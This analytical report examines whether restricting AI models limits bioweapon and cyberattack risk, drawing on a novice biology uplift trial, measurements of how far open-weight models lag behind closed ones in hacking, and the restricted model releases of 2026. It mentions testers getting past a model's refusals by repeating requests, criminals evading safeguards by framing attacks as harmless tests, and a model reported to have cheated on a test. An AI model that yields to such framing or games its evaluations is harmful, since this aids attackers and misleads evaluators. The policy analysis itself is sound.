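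An AI system that could do a specialist's work would have met the need al-Zawahiri saw. But Rauf was a specialist, and he lacked the microbe and the money. On this evidence, al-Qaeda was closer to the row in the table for those who lack materials, at least until 2000. We know less about how far Sufaat might have got, and an American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies first thought.

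After his followers' repeated failures, Asahara decided that the United States was exaggerating the threat in its warnings to lure groups like his into wasting their time. The United States probably had no such plan, but a warning could still do some good by drawing attackers to a weapon they can't build. Relying on this would be risky, because some attackers will be more competent than Aum and would see the same warning.

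The memo is relevant to AI because a developer that withholds a model usually explains why. That explanation may make more people want the capability, even as the restriction makes it harder to get. If publicity made 10% more people try, the restriction would have to cut the chance of success per attempt by about 9% to keep the expected number of successes the same. One memo isn't enough to estimate the size of this effect, but it does give developers and officials a reason to describe a danger without implying that it is easy to bring about.

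### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI supplies the missing skill. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that imitate the steps of making a virus, using a harmless one. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

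The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had expected far more successes in both groups, as had the specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed in a companion study.

| Completing the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
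| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

With only nine successes in total, chance could have changed the ratio a lot. If two more people with AI had finished, it would have been above 1. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The interval includes the ratios that the researchers and forecasters expected, so the trial did not refute their view of how much AI multiplies a novice's chances, but it did show that they had badly underestimated how hard the work is.

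A standard calculation from the same counts puts AI's absolute effect on the completion rate between a fall of 10 percentage points and a rise of 7, which rules out the 15-point gain in the forecast. The top of that range is also below the 10-point rise in ability that Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had imagined in his model of bioterrorism, although he was considering science graduates and a different task.

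Both ways of stating the result matter for risk. Doubling a small chance of success doubles the expected harm from that source, but a chance that was close to zero remains close to zero. Even at the top of the interval, only about 17% of novices with AI would have completed the sequence in a fully equipped laboratory with every ingredient in stock.

With only nine successes, the trial's finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that AI gives novices no help. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial like theirs would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect (its statistical power). Even if AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been only 73%.

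Other measures favour AI slightly. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) The estimated probability that AI helped at all is about 86%. This analysis deserves less trust than one planned in advance, and it still allows for the possibility that AI had no effect or made success less likely.

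The researchers' model gives an estimate of 1.3 for how many times as likely AI makes the whole core sequence, again with an interval that includes no effect. Multiplying 1.4 by itself three times would give almost three, but that overstates the gain because the same able people tend to succeed at each task. The model allows for this.

People with AI also led at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. Such help might keep someone going who would otherwise give up in the first week. An eight-week trial can't show whether more people with AI would eventually finish.

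### Why the models helped so little

The AI users each sent about 23 prompts a day. The models gave usable step-by-step advice on growing cells, but in the DNA task they often recommended the wrong sequences and ingredients, and the novices couldn't spot the errors, which is the weakness Ouagrham-Gormley describes. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

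But the trial also counts against a strong version of her argument. More than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells without a mentor, although this is supposed to need skill that a mentor passes on to a student. People can learn at least some tacit knowledge from video. Nearly everyone failed the harder tasks, so we can't tell from this trial how much of the rest they could learn that way.

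Over the eight weeks, the people with AI lowered their estimate of how much it had helped them, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped. An attacker who has never tried to use AI in a laboratory may overrate it in the same way. That would make attempts more likely without making them more successful. Cohen's display of a bag of sugar may have had the same effect on al-Qaeda.

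A classifier can't take away more help than the model gives without it. The models in the trial ran without classifiers, so the modest benefit they gave is about the most that classifiers could have denied to similar people doing similar work with models of that date. Classifiers therefore probably made little difference to what an isolated novice could do in mid-2025.

These results don't translate directly to a real attack. A real attempt would have been harder, because the participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate exercises. But they also had only a few weeks, could use AI only during sessions, and had four hours of training in using it. Two in five never uploaded a picture of their work. Newer models may also make fewer of the errors that held the participants back, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures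 as a worst case.

### Experts, newer models and design tools

Leaders of AI companies sounded much more worried in 2026. According to Bergen, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned in June that some AI systems now beat virologists with doctorates on questions about technical laboratory procedures. That is a serious claim, but models had already outperformed experts on several biology tests when Hong and colleagues chose models for their study, and the novices still struggled. Such tests measure how well a model answers questions written by experts, but a novice often doesn't know what to ask.

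Bergen also describes a test, published in July 2026, in which the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave what the testers considered real assistance with making such a weapon or planning an attack. This is good evidence that many safeguards let dangerous information through, but weaker evidence of danger, because nobody tried to carry out the advice, and advice that looks helpful may not work in practice.

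A trained team is more likely than a novice to get serious uplift from AI, because it can recognise a bad answer, ask a better question and do the practical work. Aum's virologist trying to grow bacteria was partly in this position, as is any competent group that lacks one speciality. Hong and colleagues mention other studies in which AI did help trained researchers work faster. If a developer tests only novices to decide when to restrict a model, it will therefore overlook the people who could gain most. These people are far fewer than novices, but each would start with a better chance of making a weapon.

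AI can also help to design new agents, as well as explain how to make known ones. In August 2026 scientists at Stanford announced that they had made 16 new viruses designed by an AI program. The viruses infect bacteria and are harmless to people. In 2022 researchers had shown that a drug-discovery model could propose thousands of potentially toxic compounds within hours. The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin replied that a list of chemicals is far from a stable substance that someone can make, since drug companies find few usable compounds among millions of candidates. Aum and al-Qaeda could not produce even an agent that already existed in nature, so a lack of new designs was not what stopped them. Design could be the main obstacle for a state or a well-funded laboratory that can already do the rest.

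### Which control fits which attacker

How much restricting a model helps depends on what else the attacker has. Someone with no laboratory, materials or experience faces so many obstacles that removing one rarely matters. For them, controls on materials and on services such as made-to-order DNA are likely to matter more than a chatbot's refusal, because those controls still work after the attacker finds advice elsewhere. Aum avoided the suppliers most likely to have what it needed because it feared leaving a trail, and Rauf never found a supplier.

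Those controls are much weaker against people with a legitimate reason to handle dangerous microbes. A working laboratory can place orders that would look suspicious from a cult, and Ivins did not need to order anything. If such people already know how to make the weapon they want, restricting AI won't stop them either. The remaining safeguards are those inside the laboratory, such as limits on who may work there and checks on the stocks. But if they lack one kind of expertise and can't safely ask a colleague, a lack of guidance may be what stops them. Restricting a model could then determine whether they succeed, provided that no other model would answer the same questions.

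## How long can access to an AI capability be restricted?

Withholding a model stops protecting people once attackers can run an equally good one themselves. Most estimates put open-weight models in 2026 four to eight months behind the best closed models at hacking.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Training the most capable models costs more each year because developers use more chips and data, but matching an older model's performance gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) cites OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. By 2022 a company called Mosaic said that it could match GPT-3 at one-tenth of that price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $500 million would cost $50 million to match after two years and $5 million after four. One company's claim about one model is weak evidence of how fast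 costs fall, but they are clearly falling. By 2024, 29 organisations had each used more computing power to train a model than OpenAI used for GPT-3.

The cost falls for several reasons. Newer chips do more calculations per dollar, and better training methods need fewer calculations for the same result. Published research saves latecomers from repeating failed experiments. A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation.

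Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of improving its model Kimi K3 through distillation, that is, by training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Kimi K3 does well on general tests but much worse at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so a rival that copied Fable's answers would have got few answers to such requests. Neither the accusation nor this explanation has been proven, but if both are right, a filter meant for ordinary users also slows the spread of a capability to other developers.

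Most attackers will never train a large model, but once any developer publishes the weights of a capable one, everyone else only has to pay to run it. How long a restriction lasts therefore depends more on when a developer first chooses to publish such weights than on when a criminal group could afford to train a model. Theft or a leak could end the restriction sooner.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds that a rule covering every model above a fixed capability level would apply to more and more small actors, perhaps eventually to individuals. A rule that covers only the most capable models at any given time stays manageable, but it stops covering a dangerous capability as soon as better models appear.

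### When enforcement becomes too expensive

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report from the research organisation RAND, works out what falling costs mean for governments that try to keep a capability from untrustworthy actors. Each actor compares the value of the capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find it worth having. The authorities will tolerate access for only some of them, so the number they have to keep out grows. One way to write this is

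G(t) = N(t) − A

where N(t) is the number of actors who value the capability at more than it costs at time t, A is the number whose access the authorities accept, and G(t) is the gap that enforcement has to cover. The restriction becomes unsustainable when covering the gap costs more than the authorities can keep paying.

In an invented example, ten actors would pay the initial price of $100 million for an AI capability. The price halves every year, and each halving doubles the number of willing buyers. The authorities accept the original ten and can police 100 others. They have to keep out 10 actors after one year, 30 after two, 70 after three and 150 after four, so the number exceeds what they can police about halfway through the fourth year. An export control that doubled the price would postpone this by a year. Doubling the number of actors they could police would postpone it by about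 eleven months. To gain another year, they would have to double the price or the policing again.

Controls can therefore weaken even if nobody changes the policy. Sytsma does not think failure is inevitable, because it requires three conditions at once and policy can influence two of them. Measures that raise the price, such as export controls and rules on renting computing power, mainly affect marginal actors. Sytsma advises governments to prolong the delay these measures create by investing in enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Regulating a few suppliers would fit that description better than monitoring every possible user. Governments should then use the delay to secure whatever else an attacker needs to turn the capability into harm, such as dangerous microbes, since that may stay scarce after the models are widely available.

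The framework probably makes the decline in price look smoother than it will be. In the example, the price halves each year, but publishing a model's weights would cut it to almost nothing in a day and give all the remaining buyers access at once. Most of those buyers would have ordinary uses in mind, so the number of actors to police is a poor measure of how many would do harm. For both reasons, the lag between closed and open models is a better guide to how long a restriction can last than the cost of training.

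### How far open models trail

The usual way to measure the lag is to find the closed model that performs as well as a given open one and count the months between their releases. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for the hacking abilities of two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

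AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as attacking a website or breaking a cipher. The tasks range from ones that would suit a data analyst who knows little about security to ones that would suit an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

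The models then attacked simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. AISI concluded that the leading open models trailed closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

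That range leaves out AISI's result on The Last Ones, one of its network tests, where V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best closed model even when it came out, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best closed models on this test. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspects that open models generalise less well than their scores on short tasks suggest. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the wider gap on long tasks fits his view.

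AISI also notes that the simulated networks had no defenders to notice an attack, and that the testers probably underestimated the open models' abilities slightly because they did not tune them. The figures cover only hacking, and AISI warns against applying them to other capabilities.

Neither price nor safeguards would have hindered an attacker much. A full-length attempt on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28 on tasks that both models always solved. These comparisons use advertised prices, so the real costs may differ. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

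### Why the measurements disagree

Whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 has caught up with American models depends on the test. When it launched in July 2026, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of how well models build web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which asked each model to build the most powerful exploit it could for each of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the best American models averaged 76%. Those models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

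In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and Moonshot later released its weights. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, about three months older, had completed the attack in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, the difference could be chance. The lag is about three months counting to an open model's first success, and longer counting to when open models can complete the attack reliably.

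Developers also choose which results to publish. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4-Pro looked about as capable as closed models two months older. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, included some that are not public, and estimated the lag at about eight months. In one of the private tests, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4-Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On three public mathematics tests, V4-Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6, but both scored above 90%, and tests that nearly every model passes can't show much of a gap.

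CAISI combines its tests with a method that educators use to compare students who sat different exams:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ converts the difference between θ and δ into a probability. CAISI then checks when American models reached the same θ. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4-Pro's odds.

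The lag also depends on the skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking.

| Open model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | About 2 |
| V4-Pro | Narrow hacking tasks, AISI | 5 |
| V4-Pro | Five fields combined, CAISI | About 8 |
| V4-Pro | Simulated network, AISI | More than 7 |
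| GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks, AISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability, CAISI | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network, AISI | Just under 7 |

Later test results differ just as much. Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports a US government estimate that it trailed by about four months. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that in Anthropic's own test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations four months earlier. The difference of six successes could easily be chance.

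The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 harder attacks, each with many dependent stages, and it completed three of them at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar test. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3's results followed a progression that Irregular had seen in closed models from December 2025 onwards, which suggests a lag of up to eight months. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted in public code. Code memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successes that the testers examined. Closed models also use memorized code, so tests built on public code can make any model look better at finding unknown flaws than it is.

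In November 2026 the testing company Vals compared a DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that, across two simulated networks, OpenAI's model met about 81% of the goals and DeepSeek's met 73%. The gap was wider in the harder network, where the model had to break into one company to reach another. There, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's met 21. An attempt cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's. To estimate how many months the eight-point overall gap represents, we would need to know how quickly closed models had improved on the same test.

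The same month, another company, A Security, reported that an open model had beaten five closed ones at finding flaws planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* says that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws. But the closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, not Anthropic, and the result doesn't show how well any of the models would carry out longer attacks.

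On balance, open models are close behind closed models on short, well-defined tasks and further behind on long attacks and difficult exploits. An attacker who can plan the attack and use a model for individual steps could therefore benefit from an open model sooner than one who needs the model to do everything.

### Shorter lags and faster progress

A shorter lag does not necessarily mean that open models are closer in ability, because closed models have also been improving faster. AISI tracks the length of hacking task, measured in a human expert's time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. If that length doubles every D months, a lag of L months means that closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

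2^(L/D)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that D, the doubling time for task length, was eight months. At that rate, a lag of six to ten months corresponded to a difference in task length of about 1.7 to 2.4 times. By February 2026, AISI's estimate of D had fallen to 4.7 months, so a lag of four to seven months corresponded to a difference of about 1.8 to 2.8 times. Each month of lag thus represented a larger difference in capability, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *On Kimi K3* by calling the months "denser" than before.

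A country that wants better hackers than its rivals cares about the difference in ability at a given moment, while a hospital that has to fix its computers before criminals get today's best closed model cares about how many months it has, and that number has fallen.

AISI cautioned in July that its figures did not predict how soon open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3's result in Anthropic's test suggests that one part of that jump took about four months to reproduce. Other parts seem to take longer, since three months after the jump Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any of the 41 Chrome cases.

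### The hardened network

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route for the attacker to find, and its security is much stronger. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

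Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* gives several reasons to interpret the result cautiously. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff, and one important Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The result therefore shows what the models can do once an attacker is inside a fairly well-protected network that nobody is watching.

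Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agreed that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Using a lag of four to six months, it expected open models to have similar abilities during 2027. GPT-6 Astra was already out by October 2026, so with that lag an open equivalent would arrive by about April 2027. The forecast assumes that open developers can reproduce this jump as quickly as earlier ones, and that at least one of them will publish the result. AISI's failed prediction about its own test is a reason not to count on a longer wait.

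### What a few months are worth

A restriction creates a preparation window by keeping attackers from using a closed model until an open equivalent arrives. Without restrictions, open models would probably still trail closed ones, but attackers could use the closed models immediately. If a closed model's filters are easy to evade, the window may be much shorter than the lag between closed and open models.

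Suppose that a new model can exploit a certain set of vulnerable systems, and that defenders fix half of those remaining every h months. The share still vulnerable after t months is

V(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

If h is three months, about 40% of the systems are still vulnerable after four months, 20% after seven and 10% after ten. The table gives figures for other rates of repair.

| Time to fix half of what remains | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
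|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% | 31% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% | 56% |
| No repairs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In this model, repairing twice as fast does as much good as doubling the length of the window. Fewer systems are still vulnerable after four months if defenders fix half of those remaining every month than after ten months if they fix half every three months. If nobody repairs anything, a longer window only postpones the same attacks.

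Real repairs are unlikely to follow such a neat curve, because defenders need time to learn what the new model can do and to find the flaws it would exploit. If they take two months to start, a four-month window leaves 63% of the systems vulnerable instead of 40%. That delay uses up half of a four-month window but only a fifth of a ten-month one, so defenders who start late lose the most from the recent shortening of the lag.

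Some systems may also be impossible to repair. If a fifth of all systems run software that nobody maintains, and defenders fix half of the rest every three months, 52% are still vulnerable after four months and 28% after ten. The share never falls below 20%, however long the window lasts. This is one reason the NCSC advises organisations to replace or take offline any internet-facing systems they can't patch, as well as to fix other flaws within hours.

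Harm may fall proportionally less than the number of vulnerable systems. A criminal group that can handle ten victims a month will still find ten if 40% of a country's hospitals remain vulnerable. It would attack less often only if suitable targets became scarce or took much longer to find. But if an attacker wants to get into one particular hospital, the chance of finding it vulnerable falls in proportion to the share of hospitals that remain vulnerable.

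Defences against biological weapons take longer to build than a software patch, because they include laboratories, vaccine factories and checks on DNA orders. If halving the remaining weaknesses took three years, 87% of them would remain after a seven-month restriction. A restriction on a model that helps with biological weapons would have to last for years to help defenders much, unless they had started work well before the model appeared.

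## What did the restricted AI releases of 2026 change?

In 2026, two developers and the US government restricted access to AI models because they were good at hacking. Within months, open-weight models came close to the same ability. This is the closest thing yet to a natural experiment in restricting access to AI, but it is imperfect because defenders began fixing software on a huge scale at the same time.

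| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations |
| April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to everyone, with safeguards |
| 12 June | The US government restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switches both off |
| 22 June | Z.AI releases GLM-5.2 |
| 14 August | Z.AI announces GLM-5.3 but delays its weights for two weeks |
| 17–21 October | The worst days of "Black October" |
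| 5 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers |

### How the restrictions worked

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long, so it gave its launch partners and over 40 other organisations access through Project Glasswing to let them fix important software first. About 150 more organisations joined later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026).

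OpenAI instead released GPT-5.5 to any customer and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests, according to Lawfare. Security staff whose requests were blocked could prove their identity and get looser safeguards through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. By August OpenAI also had a two-tier programme called Daybreak. Approved users of Daybreak Blue get general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and users of Daybreak Red get models that OpenAI built for finding and exploiting flaws.

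GPT-5.5 was part of the same jump in hacking ability as Mythos Preview, so an attacker who wanted something similar could sign up for it. The attacker then had to get past its filters, and OpenAI could check the logs. Because one company withheld the capability while another sold something close to it behind safeguards, the events of 2026 don't show what withholding a model achieves by itself. Nobody offered a similar capability without safeguards until open models caught up.

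The government restricted access three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with safeguards against offensive use. Mythos 5 was a closely related model with some of those safeguards lifted. *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, and access returned about 18 days later.

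### What early access fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. In October, Anthropic raised its figures. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of its partners. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that 33 organisations supplied the data and that over 9,300 patches had been released.

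The main count from outside Anthropic is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws. It follows the findings that Anthropic reports publicly. By 9 November, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of those findings and 15 of the fixes had been added since September.

| What the count covers | Flaws or findings | Fixes | Share |
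|---|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| All open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Partners' and Anthropic's findings, October | About 135,000 | Over 9,300 | 7% |
| Anthropic's public list, 9 November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
| Anthropic's open-source findings, 30 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The last row comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The rules for what counts as a finding or a fix probably differ between the last two rows, because a list that gained 15 fixes in about two months is unlikely to have gained 400 in the next three weeks.

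Glasswing fixed more than 217 flaws in total. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox after finding them with Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's public list must leave out many of the flaws that partners fixed in their own products. But the 129,000 figure comes from a survey that outsiders can't check. After the May update, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, which is harder to accept. According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, AISI found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks, although those test attacking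 networks rather than finding flaws.

Finding flaws became much easier than fixing them. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who have to read each report, decide whether it matters and write a fix that breaks nothing else. Anthropic admitted in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down, according to an article on longform.social that quotes the company. Some reports were also wrong or trivial. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities, although Anthropic claims that 94% of its findings are correct. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised to shift its support from finding flaws to getting fixes written and installed.

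The May figures suggest that maintainers prioritized the worst flaws, which would make the low share of fixes matter less. If the 530 serious flaws were among the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported, maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious ones and 2% of the rest.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the flaws in time, or attackers may have had no interest in most of them, in which case the fixes prevented very little.

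Later models kept finding more flaws. Mozilla had already repaired hundreds with Anthropic's help when a better model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, found more. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model found 81 new flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. OpenAI said the model also helped to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. That search cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per flaw. News reports disagree about how many of these flaws have fixes. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a report that developers had patched everything, while CNA wrote on the day of release that Mozilla had begun to issue fixes.

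### What attackers did

In October, security specialists started to talk of "Black October" because so many critical flaws and break-ins became public within days of each other. The most serious flaws were in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of the websites whose language outsiders can identify. These flaws could let an attacker take control of the computer that runs a website. Researchers had suspected flaws of this kind since 2004, but nobody could make an attack work. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that two security groups did so in 2026, one using OpenAI's models and the other, which Google owns, using Google's.

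They told PHP's maintainers, who planned to release a fix on 21 October, but details leaked hours before it was ready. Attempted attacks then rose from thousands to millions, according to the head of the internet company Cloudflare. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, cites a report from Amazon that attacks had begun by 17 October, before the leak. He also quotes the head of a security company, who said its team had heard only that something was coming in PHP and found the flaw that night by giving a leading model a very basic request.

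Six months after Glasswing began, PHP, one of the most widely used pieces of software in the world, still had two critical flaws. This counts against the idea that early access had already made the internet safe. The case better supports giving defenders strong models, since they found the flaws and had a fix nearly ready. We don't know whether the attackers of 17 October used AI or simply heard about the discovery.

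Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) cites an article in The Information about hackers who largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America. They used models from Anthropic, Moonshot and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), and got around some of the safeguards by presenting the targets as harmless tests. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes one criminal who used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies and another who used a tool called ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. It does not identify the models involved.

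In the Latin American case, at least one of the developers sells only closed models, so a closed model's filters and logs did not prevent the attacks. But nobody has reported that the hackers had Mythos Preview or anything like it. If they used a model on general sale, withholding the most capable one did not stop them because they did not need it.

People can easily mistake evidence that AI could have carried out an attack for evidence that it did. In October, someone attacked refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, and many people assumed that AI was involved. Researchers at the security company Claroty then showed that they could use AI to build exploits for the same systems in 28 minutes, for about $6. That makes the suspicion plausible, but no one has confirmed it. Counts of disclosed flaws, which Google says have doubled this year, are also a poor measure of attacks, because much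 of the rise comes from defenders finding more flaws.

Most criminals may not need new software flaws. TrustedSec's *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* argues that gangs still make their money from stolen passwords, fake emails and old, unpatched flaws. Losing access to a model that finds unknown flaws would hardly affect such a gang.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks closed models did hold attackers back, but through surveillance, because attackers knew that the developer kept a record of their methods and targets that investigators might later read. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argued that GLM-5.2 removed this deterrent because anyone can run it privately. If he is right, attackers should leave closed models from late June onwards. The Latin American hackers were still using at least one closed model.

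### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

Several prominent people warned in April of the harm Mythos Preview could do if it got out. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October that they were wrong. He wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published the model's weights in April, there would have been more attacks, but the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought existing trends would have accelerated, with no step change in risk.

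He cited GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos Preview. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign that much had changed.

Then came Black October, and on 30 October Lambert (2026) returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stands by his argument but admits that he is nervous about it and is not a security expert. He now doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how companies maintain software. He also gives more credit to the people who predicted a period of instability without predicting collapse.

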